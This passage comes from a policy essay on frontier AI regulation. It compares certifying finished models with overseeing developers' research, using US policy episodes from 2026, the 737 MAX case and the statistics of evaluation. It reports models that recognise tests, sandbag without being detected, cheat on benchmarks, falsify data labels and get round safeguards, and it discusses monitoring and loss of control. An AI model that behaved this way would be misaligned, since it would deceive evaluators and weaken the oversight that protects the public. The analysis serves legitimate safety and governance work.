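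Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked the previous month for regulation closer to the FAA's. Any model above a computing threshold would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The testing could be done by a government agency or by private firms that the government authorised and inspected. In either case, the government could block or reverse a release. The law would limit this power to the four dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

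Amodei previously supported only transparency laws. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a binding law might have burdened developers while missing the real dangers. He came to support binding law after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. His argument is also a reason to keep the standard easy to amend, since the next danger may be just as unfamiliar.

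Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays Politico's reporting, describes a much more cautious bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had evaded its developer's control.

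Under certification, a developer cannot release a model until someone finds that it is good enough. The draft shifts the burden of proof to the government, so the developer can go ahead unless the government persuades a judge that catastrophe is close. The draft therefore combines compulsory testing with emergency suspensions. The grounds for suspension don't include automated AI research, one of the four dangers Amodei named in June. The draft would also bar every other agency and official from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use, which would restrict research oversight too.

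Anthropic does not see its bill as a retreat. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says it represents the framework the company had been advocating since June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

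There is a decent case for involving a judge. Officials can abuse a power to block products, and a company that has angered the administration may want somebody else to decide, as Anthropic learned in June.

### The order, the shutdown and the delay

In May 2026 the White House had a draft executive order that would have required developers to submit frontier models for a 90-day review before release. President Trump rejected it on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web. He signed a much weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

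*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models were covered. Ropes & Gray point out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The government already had a civilian tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had voluntary agreements with developers to examine their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new assessments to build on that work.

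Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which would normally happen before the public gets it. This is narrower than the news reports that often described the order as a review 30 days before release. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models.

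Ten days after the signing, the administration showed that it could stop a model anyway. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 when researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, as reported by TechCentral, they simply asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker models from its rivals could do the same. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, still placed both models under export controls, which were designed for physical goods, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide on 12 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

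Anthropic complained that the negotiation had no rules, protocol or playbook. House members from both parties had a similar complaint. Duncan (2026) reported on 18 June that they had written to demand the reasons for the controls and ask whether other companies should expect the same. The government had given no official explanation.

The government soon also delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Axios describes both interventions as improvised regulation driven by fears about cybersecurity. Officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off policy was untenable.

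The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. The order did not require the agencies to publish it, and whatever they produced did not become a binding approval. In October, Yeni Şafak still described American policy as relying mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders.

Neither intervention was certification, even though the government controlled access to a model in both. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 after its launch and had announced no standard that the model had failed. Outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had to fix, or whether a rival's model would fail too. The delay to GPT-5.6 was closer to certification in its timing, but officials could hold the model back without having to say what would satisfy them, so approval was at their discretion.

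Certification can involve some secrecy. A driving examiner can keep the route secret because the learner knows the rules of the road, and both *Certified Safe* and Hassabis call for hidden tests for this reason. The NSA has a further reason for secrecy, since publishing a benchmark of advanced hacking might help hackers. Officials could still certify models against a classified standard if they fixed it in advance, told developers what it required and applied it equally to everyone, although the public would have to trust that they applied it equally. Without such a standard, developers cannot design a model to pass and courts have little to review. The R Street Institute, a think tank that TechCentral quotes, warned after the shutdown that officials could now use export controls against any company "that becomes inconvenient".

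The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 determines which models the framework covers, so it would not fill this gap even if the NSA published it. No score on it allows or forbids a release, and the order gives no one the power to refuse one. The framework therefore does not certify models, but it gives the government early notice of a dangerous one, which is useful for fixing vulnerable software before hackers can exploit it.

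| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's June plan | Anthropic's October draft | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those above set benchmark scores | Those above a computing threshold | The most powerful models | Those above a classified hacking benchmark |
| Tester | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | An agency or authorised private firms | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The federal government |
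| Ground for stopping a release | Failing the tests, once they are compulsory | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries | None |
| Who decides | The body | The government | A federal judge | The developer |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release | Before release, with no set period | A report within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |

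### Previews, updates and open weights

A developer planning a limited preview would need certification before the first partner company gets access. This is the right time to require it if the danger is hacking, because one careless partner may be enough to let a model's abilities reach criminals. It also prevents a developer from avoiding certification by calling a launch to millions of people a preview. The certifier could accept less evidence for a preview than for a general release, much as the FDA lets volunteers take a drug that it hasn't yet approved for sale. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* suits this well, since the agency could approve a model for only a short list of companies. Any such law would need an exception for outside evaluators, who must use a model before approval to test it for the certifier.

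Updates are harder to classify. Fine-tuning can make a model safer, but it can also make it better at writing malicious software, so the law cannot sort updates by technique. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers notify the agency when they fine-tune a released model to fix a safety problem, and that they be allowed to keep offering it while the agency repeats some of the tests. Changing a model before approval would require repeating many more tests. This gives developers a reason to get a model certified early and change it afterwards, unless the agency treats a large update as a new model.

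Some developers let customers fine-tune a model for their own purposes, which complicates certification further. Carpenter and Ezell note that these customers usually know less about the model than its maker and are less able to test it. Certifying thousands of customised versions would be impractical, so it makes more sense to test the original model by fine-tuning it in the most dangerous ways a customer could. *Certified Safe* recommends this whenever customers will be able to fine-tune the model. These tests would still miss gains in capability from new software built around the model. Because such software leaves the model's parameters unchanged, there is no update to certify, and the certifier can only find the danger by testing the model again with the new software.

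Unlike other kinds of release, an open-weight release can't be withdrawn, because no authority can recall the parameters once people have downloaded them. A developer can repair the version on its own servers but not the copies on other people's computers, so the plan in Hassabis's framework to fix serious vulnerabilities after release would do little good. A certifier should therefore test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. It could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, while withdrawal is still possible.

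## What a regulator must know under each approach

How much a regulator has to know about a company depends on the kind of rule it enforces. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide a company's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage they target. A rule about actions might require a chemical plant to install a particular filter. A rule about outputs would limit the plant's emissions and let it decide how to comply. A rule about planning, which they call management-based regulation, would require the plant to identify its own hazards, choose controls for them and check that the controls work.

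American meat inspection moved towards rules about planning in the 1990s. Inspectors had examined carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where they could control each one, set a limit at each point, and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. A company doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but it breaks the rules if the plan turns out to be inadequate.

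Coglianese and Lazer use two tests to choose among the three kinds of rule. The first is how much it costs the government to measure the result, or something that closely tracks it. If measurement is cheap, officials can set a standard for results and leave the method to the company. The second is whether companies work in similar ways and keep the same technology for years. If they do, officials can find a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. The case for rules about planning is strong where results are hard to measure and companies differ or keep changing, because a company can usually find a way to reduce a danger more cheaply than an official can. But a company has little reason to pay for the public's safety or to reveal what it knows, so the government still has to make it plan properly and carry out the plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required companies to plan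 how to use less of them, but not to follow the plans.

Frontier AI does badly on the first test. The result that matters most is the absence of a catastrophe, and a year without one is weak evidence that the risk was low, so officials have to rely on proxies such as evaluation scores. Some proxies are fairly direct. For example, a chemist can judge whether a model's instructions for making a known nerve agent would work. It is much harder to score how likely a model is to sabotage its developer's research when it gets the chance, so a standard for results suits misuse better than loss of control.

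On the second test, the five to ten American developers are a more uniform group than the food industry, since they all train large models in broadly similar ways. But their methods change within months, so a prescribed method would soon be out of date. Coglianese and Lazer would therefore recommend rules about planning for most of frontier AI.

This favours research oversight, but less strongly than it seems to. A certifier can ask for evidence about plans and methods as well as scores. Some research oversight also prescribes actions, such as a 60-day waiting period, which an official can enforce with little more than reliable dates and a record of what each model worked on. Coglianese and Lazer also leave aside whether a regulation is worth its cost, because they take the government's goal as given.

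### Nine kinds of information

| Information | Which approach needs it | Who holds it | How to check it | What leaks if it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access (being able to run the model) | Both | Developer | Confirm that the tested version is the one in use | Ways around the safeguards |
| Weights | Certification of open-weight models; otherwise seldom either | Developer and any cloud company storing them | Compare a digital fingerprint of the file with the copy in use | The whole model |
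| Training data | Oversight; certification if the model may have seen the test questions | Developer and its data suppliers | Search samples and compare them with training records | Trade secrets, personal data, dangerous material |
| Internal test results | Both | Developer and outside evaluators | Repeat some tests and read the raw outputs | Dangerous abilities and unrepaired flaws |
| Failed experiments | Mainly oversight | Research teams | Compare the reported list with computing records | Dead ends that rivals can then avoid |
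| Internal usage logs | Oversight | Developer | Follow a sample of tasks from start to finish | Source code, customer data, employees' work |
| Share of research done by AI | Oversight | Developer | Recalculate it from computing and code-review records | The pace and direction of the company's research |
| Security controls | Oversight; certification if the standard covers theft | Developer's security team and cloud suppliers | Attack them with permission | A guide for thieves |
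| Staff dissent | Both, but oversight more | Employees | Interview staff privately and compare their accounts with documents | The names of people who spoke up |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Most tests only require an examiner to use the model on the developer's computers. A copy of the weights would let the examiner alter the model freely, as users of an open-weight model can, but each extra copy gives thieves another target. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. Even then, the department would be wise to leave the weights on the developer's computers whenever it can run the same test there.

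Developers have already given METR, an outside evaluator, much of what the table lists. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR also saw non-public information about how the companies used their models internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. So rival companies will open their internal models to the same evaluator, at least when they have agreed to the evaluation and can decline the next one.

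A regulator needs some information that developers don't have. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting of models, proposes that evaluators consult the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, because these agencies hold classified information that may bear on whether a release is safe. For example, a model's modest help with a pathogen is more worrying if a hostile group already has it. A private certifier would need someone in government to share this information.

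### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found three gaps in how four sets of rules treat models that developers use internally. The four are the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Senate bill mentioned above.

The scope of the rules on internal use is uncertain. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers its review. The Senate bill covers developers broadly, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore ignore the bill for as long as it kept the model in-house. European law is probably wider, since it covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use" and exempts only those built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon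 and Casper don't think a model that speeds up commercial AI development would qualify for that exemption.

The second gap is that the rules have developers assess a model at fixed moments, while an internal model keeps changing. For example, a developer might assess a system in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the system could be far more capable, yet the developer may have disclosed nothing because it judged each change too small to count. One assessed model can also become several, each adapted to a different job. The European code calls for a new assessment when the developer has reason to believe that its earlier safety argument no longer holds. This is a better trigger than a fixed date, but it leaves the judgement to the developer.

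The third gap is that a regulator may not know enough to ask. Customers, journalists and competitors notice when a model is released, but they may never learn of one used only internally. Under the Senate bill, officials could demand almost anything from a covered developer, but they would also have to demand the facts that show whether a developer is covered. New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, while California has no register. Neither state asks for the data behind a developer's summaries of its internal risks.

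This circularity matters less while the frontier consists of a few well-known companies, such as OpenAI, because officials can identify them without a register. The main difficulty is finding out which models those companies run internally and what the models do.

Incident reports only partly help, because they arrive after something has gone wrong, if they arrive at all. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the reason may partly be uncertainty about the legal duty to report, which better drafting could fix.

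Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a model does: whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with weakened safeguards. A limit on the total computing a model uses in operation would be easier to check but might be a poor measure of danger. One law could include both, with the computing limit as a backstop in case a developer understates what its models do.

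### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that a developer's report should answer, in four categories. Its definition of an internally deployed model includes models that customers can also use, as long as the developer uses them for privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the computers that train other models. This is sensible, because selling a model doesn't make the developer's internal use of it safer.

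- On capabilities, developers would disclose how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests related to automating AI research, and what share of the computing for running models goes to internal models.
- On usage, they would disclose the models' tasks, how long the models work without human direction, and how much of the training process human experts review.
- On safety measures, they would describe their monitoring, how they have tried to defeat it, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
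- On governance, they would disclose which uses they forbid, who has access, how staff can raise concerns, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues consider four questions the most valuable for the least effort. What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and how will it respond? How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? What safety measures apply? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? An examiner could check the last answer by counting. The other answers would mostly be descriptions, and a company with weak safeguards can still describe them well.

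The selection favours questions that place little burden on developers. The four questions do not cover how well the monitoring withstood a deliberate attack, although a regulator would learn more from that than from a description of the monitoring. A voluntary scheme may have to make this concession to get companies to take part, but a regulator that can compel answers and keep them confidential does not.

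Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. A report could be short if the risks had barely changed since the last one. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to adding a section to the document that accompanies a new model, because that section might omit internal work unrelated to the model. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since others could later use the reports against them. This deterrent works only if someone eventually discovers the truth, which is least likely for a model that never leaves the company.

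### Checking a process from outside

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independent auditors can check. They would disagree with a critic of research oversight who said that officials can test a product but can only take a company's word about its process.

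For this to work, a rule has to leave evidence that the developer cannot easily rewrite. One real practice makes a good example. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before wide internal deployment. Suppose the law required such a test. An examiner could check compliance in five steps:

1. Obtain the written rule, including the results that would have stopped the deployment, and confirm that the company wrote it before the test.
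2. Compare the digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model staff later used.
3. Compare the time at which the test ended with the time at which staff outside the testing team first got access, using the computers' own records.
4. Read a sample of the raw outputs and see whether the summary given to managers was fair.
5. Ask the testers, privately, whether anyone objected and what happened next.

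The examiner doesn't need to know how to build a frontier model to do any of this, but the fourth step requires somebody who can recognise a bad result. An examiner who follows every step could still end up confirming that the company faithfully carried out a poor test.

Examiners can also try to defeat a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This applies product testing to a process, and it gives a much better idea of whether the monitoring works than well-documented monitoring policies do.

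The voluntary accord that the White House and six companies signed in September has the outline of such a system. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes it, each company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings. But the accord does not set detailed standards for what the auditor must test, so two auditors could approve very different controls without breaking it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices. Agreed standards would do much to make that assessment rigorous.

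### Secrets, and people who can understand them

A regulator that learns more about a developer can also leak more. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets, which could reach competitors through a careless official, a hacker or a public records law. They point out that other industries manage comparable risks. Nuclear inspectors, for example, work at the plants and see monitoring data in real time.

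Some of this information is more sensitive than the rest. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. A developer can describe the training in general terms without helping an attacker much, whereas details of a monitoring system could show an attacker, or a misaligned model, how to avoid it. Disclosing figures on computing carries another risk, because a company that learned a rival had moved a large share of its computing to internal AI research might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would publish general summaries and give the details only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

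Research oversight is at a disadvantage here because it requires more of the sensitive information listed in the table. An agency that held every frontier developer's security plans would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. It can reduce this risk by reading documents on the developers' premises and taking away only its conclusions, which is another argument for embedded examiners. But those conclusions may be hard to defend in court if the developer keeps the evidence.

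The two approaches also need somewhat different experts. A certifier needs people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities, along with biologists, chemists and hackers who can judge what it produces. An overseer needs all of these, plus engineers who have trained large models and can tell an ordinary failed experiment from an alarming one, security specialists who can read system logs, and people who, like bank examiners, can notice when a document that should exist is missing and ask why.

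Governments are short of both groups. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, described the American government in June 2026, when officials were deciding whether models could be released. The writer knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. The administration had hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian tester, and then fired him within days. The rest of the centre's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the period. The writer expected officials to keep refusing releases until they had a standard to apply. He was not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had a model awaiting permission at the time, but his account weakens the case for choosing certification on the grounds that a government with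 little expertise can handle it.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that an AI regulator could tell developers which capabilities trigger a review without revealing how it assesses them. Export-control officials have long published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods secret. Someone would still have to choose suitable capabilities to use as triggers.

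Experts also change employers. Of Singer and colleagues, who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and another has joined Anthropic. An adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. An agency can benefit from such moves if it pays well enough to attract experts, but it will need rules on what they may do after they leave.

### The 737 MAX

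Aviation regulators have the most experience with certification, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a certifier can fail even when it has exact requirements and can inspect the aircraft. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people in total.

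The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing made MCAS far more powerful, increasing how far it could move the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and extended it to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not.

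In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete function for the FAA to evaluate. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA also failed to tell the agency about an internal test result they knew of. The House transportation committee (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. He judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

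FAA pilots could fly the aircraft as often as they liked, but to find the flaw they would have had to simulate a failed sensor with the final version of MCAS and a pilot who was slow to understand what was happening. Boeing's account gave them little reason to try that combination. A certifier that chooses its tests from a developer's description will tend to miss what the description leaves out.

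This case gives only limited support to research oversight, because the FAA followed the design for years before it certified the aircraft, and the people acting for it worked inside the company. Such access does little good if the examiners answer to the developer, or if each official sees only part of the design and nobody combines what they know. An AI agency would need examiners whose careers don't depend on the developer, prompt notice of important changes, and a senior official responsible for understanding the whole model.

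### When a certifier can manage with less

A supporter of certification can reply that most product tests need no such history. An engineer can crash-test a car without reading the manufacturer's emails. If a certifier can test the model itself, the developer doesn't have to reveal its secrets.

A regulator can certify a model while knowing little about how it was trained if three conditions hold. The danger must show up in the model's behaviour during the test. The tested model must be the one people will use, with the same tools and safeguards. And the tester must be able to try enough of the situations that matter. A test of whether an ordinary user can get a model to explain how to make a known chemical weapon comes close to meeting all three. The tester can use the same website as the public, ask in thousands of ways, and have a chemist mark the answers, so the developer's training methods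 hardly matter.

The conditions fail for dangers that need an unusual trigger, as the fault in MCAS did, and for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A good score is also hard to interpret if the model's training data included the test questions, and the certifier can't find that out by asking more questions from the same set. In each case the certifier needs information about how the developer built the model, almost as much as an overseer would ask for.

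A certifier never needs some of the information in the table, such as internal usage logs and the share of research done by AI. This makes certification cheaper and less intrusive, but only because it leaves someone else to deal with the dangers of internal use.

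## Whether tests of a finished model can show that it is safe

A certifier can test a model only a limited number of times before judging how it will behave for millions of people. Failures are easier to interpret than passes. If a model gives one tester usable help with a chemical weapon, the certifier knows that it can, but any number of harmless answers do not guarantee that the next one will be harmless. Premise C2 of the case for certification is that an authorised body can test a finished model against a published standard. Nobody doubts that such a body can run the tests, but people disagree about how strong a pass is as evidence that the model is safe.

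### What a clean result proves

Suppose a certifier gives a model 3,000 tasks typical of its use and sees no failures. If the model fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so the certifier can rule out a higher failure rate with 95 percent confidence. When a model passes every task in a large test, the upper bound on its failure rate at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of tasks.

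If a model is used ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the certifier can't tell from the test runs. Showing that the model fails at most once a day would take 30 million clean runs, which is conceivable for short questions that software can mark but infeasible for tasks that take hours. For deliberate misuse, the number of attempts one attacker can make matters more than the number of daily uses. An attacker who tries 1,000 times, with a 0.1 percent chance each time, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

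OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that the company began releasing on 3 September, includes a much larger sample. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models, and had both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

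The monitor flagged neither model for the most serious category, misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of thumb, the upper bound on the rate of such misbehaviour is therefore about 0.0055 percent, or some 550 cases in ten million uses. This estimate assumes that the monitor misses no cases and that other people's tasks resemble those of OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging internal risk than for measuring the safety of a release.

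The wording of a task can matter more than the number of runs. The evaluator Apollo Research put Astra in a simulated research project, where it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. An evaluator with only the second result would have correctly calculated an upper bound of 0.015 percent on the falsification rate for that prompt, but the rate under the plainer prompt was more than ten times that.

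### Tests that stop too early

Under-elicitation means a test understates what a model can do, usually because the tester gave the model too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, broke in on all 12 attempts.

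The results depended heavily on how long AISI let the models work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With a one-day limit on each attempt, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have been recorded as failures. With a five-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had no successes, since its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

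AISI regards these results as a minimum, because the models could do better with improved software around them, a bigger budget or a human guide. In an earlier study, AISI found that raising the cap on computing changes how capable models seem and how fast the frontier seems to move. But nobody was defending the network in Zero Energy, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results are therefore a minimum for that network, and weaker evidence of what the models could do against a well-defended company.

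In this case under-elicitation would have misled few people, because OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its safety policy, before releasing it. Under-elicitation matters more for a model just below a threshold, where a tester who gives up early could lead to the approval of a model that would otherwise have been refused.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Transformer quotes the company as saying that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI told the model to underperform in these tests, so they show that Astra can sandbag undetected but not whether it ever does so unprompted.

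### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness weakens this statistical evidence. Suppose the model in the earlier example recognises 90 percent of the 3,000 tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do for a real user. Only the other 300 runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 1 percent, or 100,000 failures a day. If the model recognised every test, the results would not set any upper bound.

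The measured rates at which models express awareness of being tested are below 90 percent but rising. Apollo found that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6 percent. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, the rates were 9.6 percent for Astra and 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports still more signs of awareness.

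At Apollo's highest figure, 3,000 tests would count as about 1,500, and the bound would only double to 0.2 percent. A certifier could compensate by running twice as many tests. But evaluators count only the cases in which the model writes in its chain of thought that it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI reports that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, and has more control over what it writes. So the true reduction may be much larger, and nobody can currently calculate it.

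A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that voiced suspicion doesn't explain Astra's better record, though unvoiced suspicion might. Apollo was more cautious about its own results. Because the model showed high awareness of being tested and testing lasted three days, Apollo didn't consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. A certifier should probably take Apollo's view, because it vouches for the model to people who never see the caveats.

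### Changes after the test

A test result describes one model with one set of instructions and tools. In simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8 percent of runs. When OpenAI gave the same model a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0 percent. The policy made little difference for Astra (3.4 percent against 3.0). A customer who built a product on Sol without the policy could see the higher rate.

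New products create the same problem. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and 26 days later added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A certifier who had examined Astra as a chatbot and coding assistant would have known little about how it behaves when it runs continuously.

Developers' updates can also invalidate earlier test results. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI saw GPT-6.2 Astra become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and adjusted the model in response. Open-weight models are more vulnerable because users can retrain them. In October, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models is an effective safeguard but may not survive fine-tuning. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for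 Future Generations (CFG), cites an older result in which stripping a language model's safeguards cost as little as $200.

Repeating a test after an update is often affordable. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total. Developing a new test is more expensive, as AISI's five months of work suggest, and a certifier needs new tests whenever models become too capable for the old ones or an update adds an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

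### When the score depends on the marking

Even a sound set of tasks may not give a certifier a reliable score if the model cheats. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model exploited faults in the test set-up or used methods that the task forbade, and it did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

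METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

Each way of marking measures something different. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work honestly, so 11.3 hours may be a fair measure of its useful ability. But finding a hidden fault in a test takes skill, and someone worried about a model escaping control should not count that as a failure. A law that required certification above 100 hours would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under one marking rule and exempted it under the other two. Legislators could avoid arguments by fixing the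 rule in advance, although a rule applied consistently can still measure the wrong thing.

AISI also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests by all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined, at rates ranging from 7.8 percent of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1 percent (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were close to those of existing models. That inference is sensible, but it relies on expert judgement and the developer's own data. A certifier legally limited to considering the official test could not have made it.

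### What tests have found

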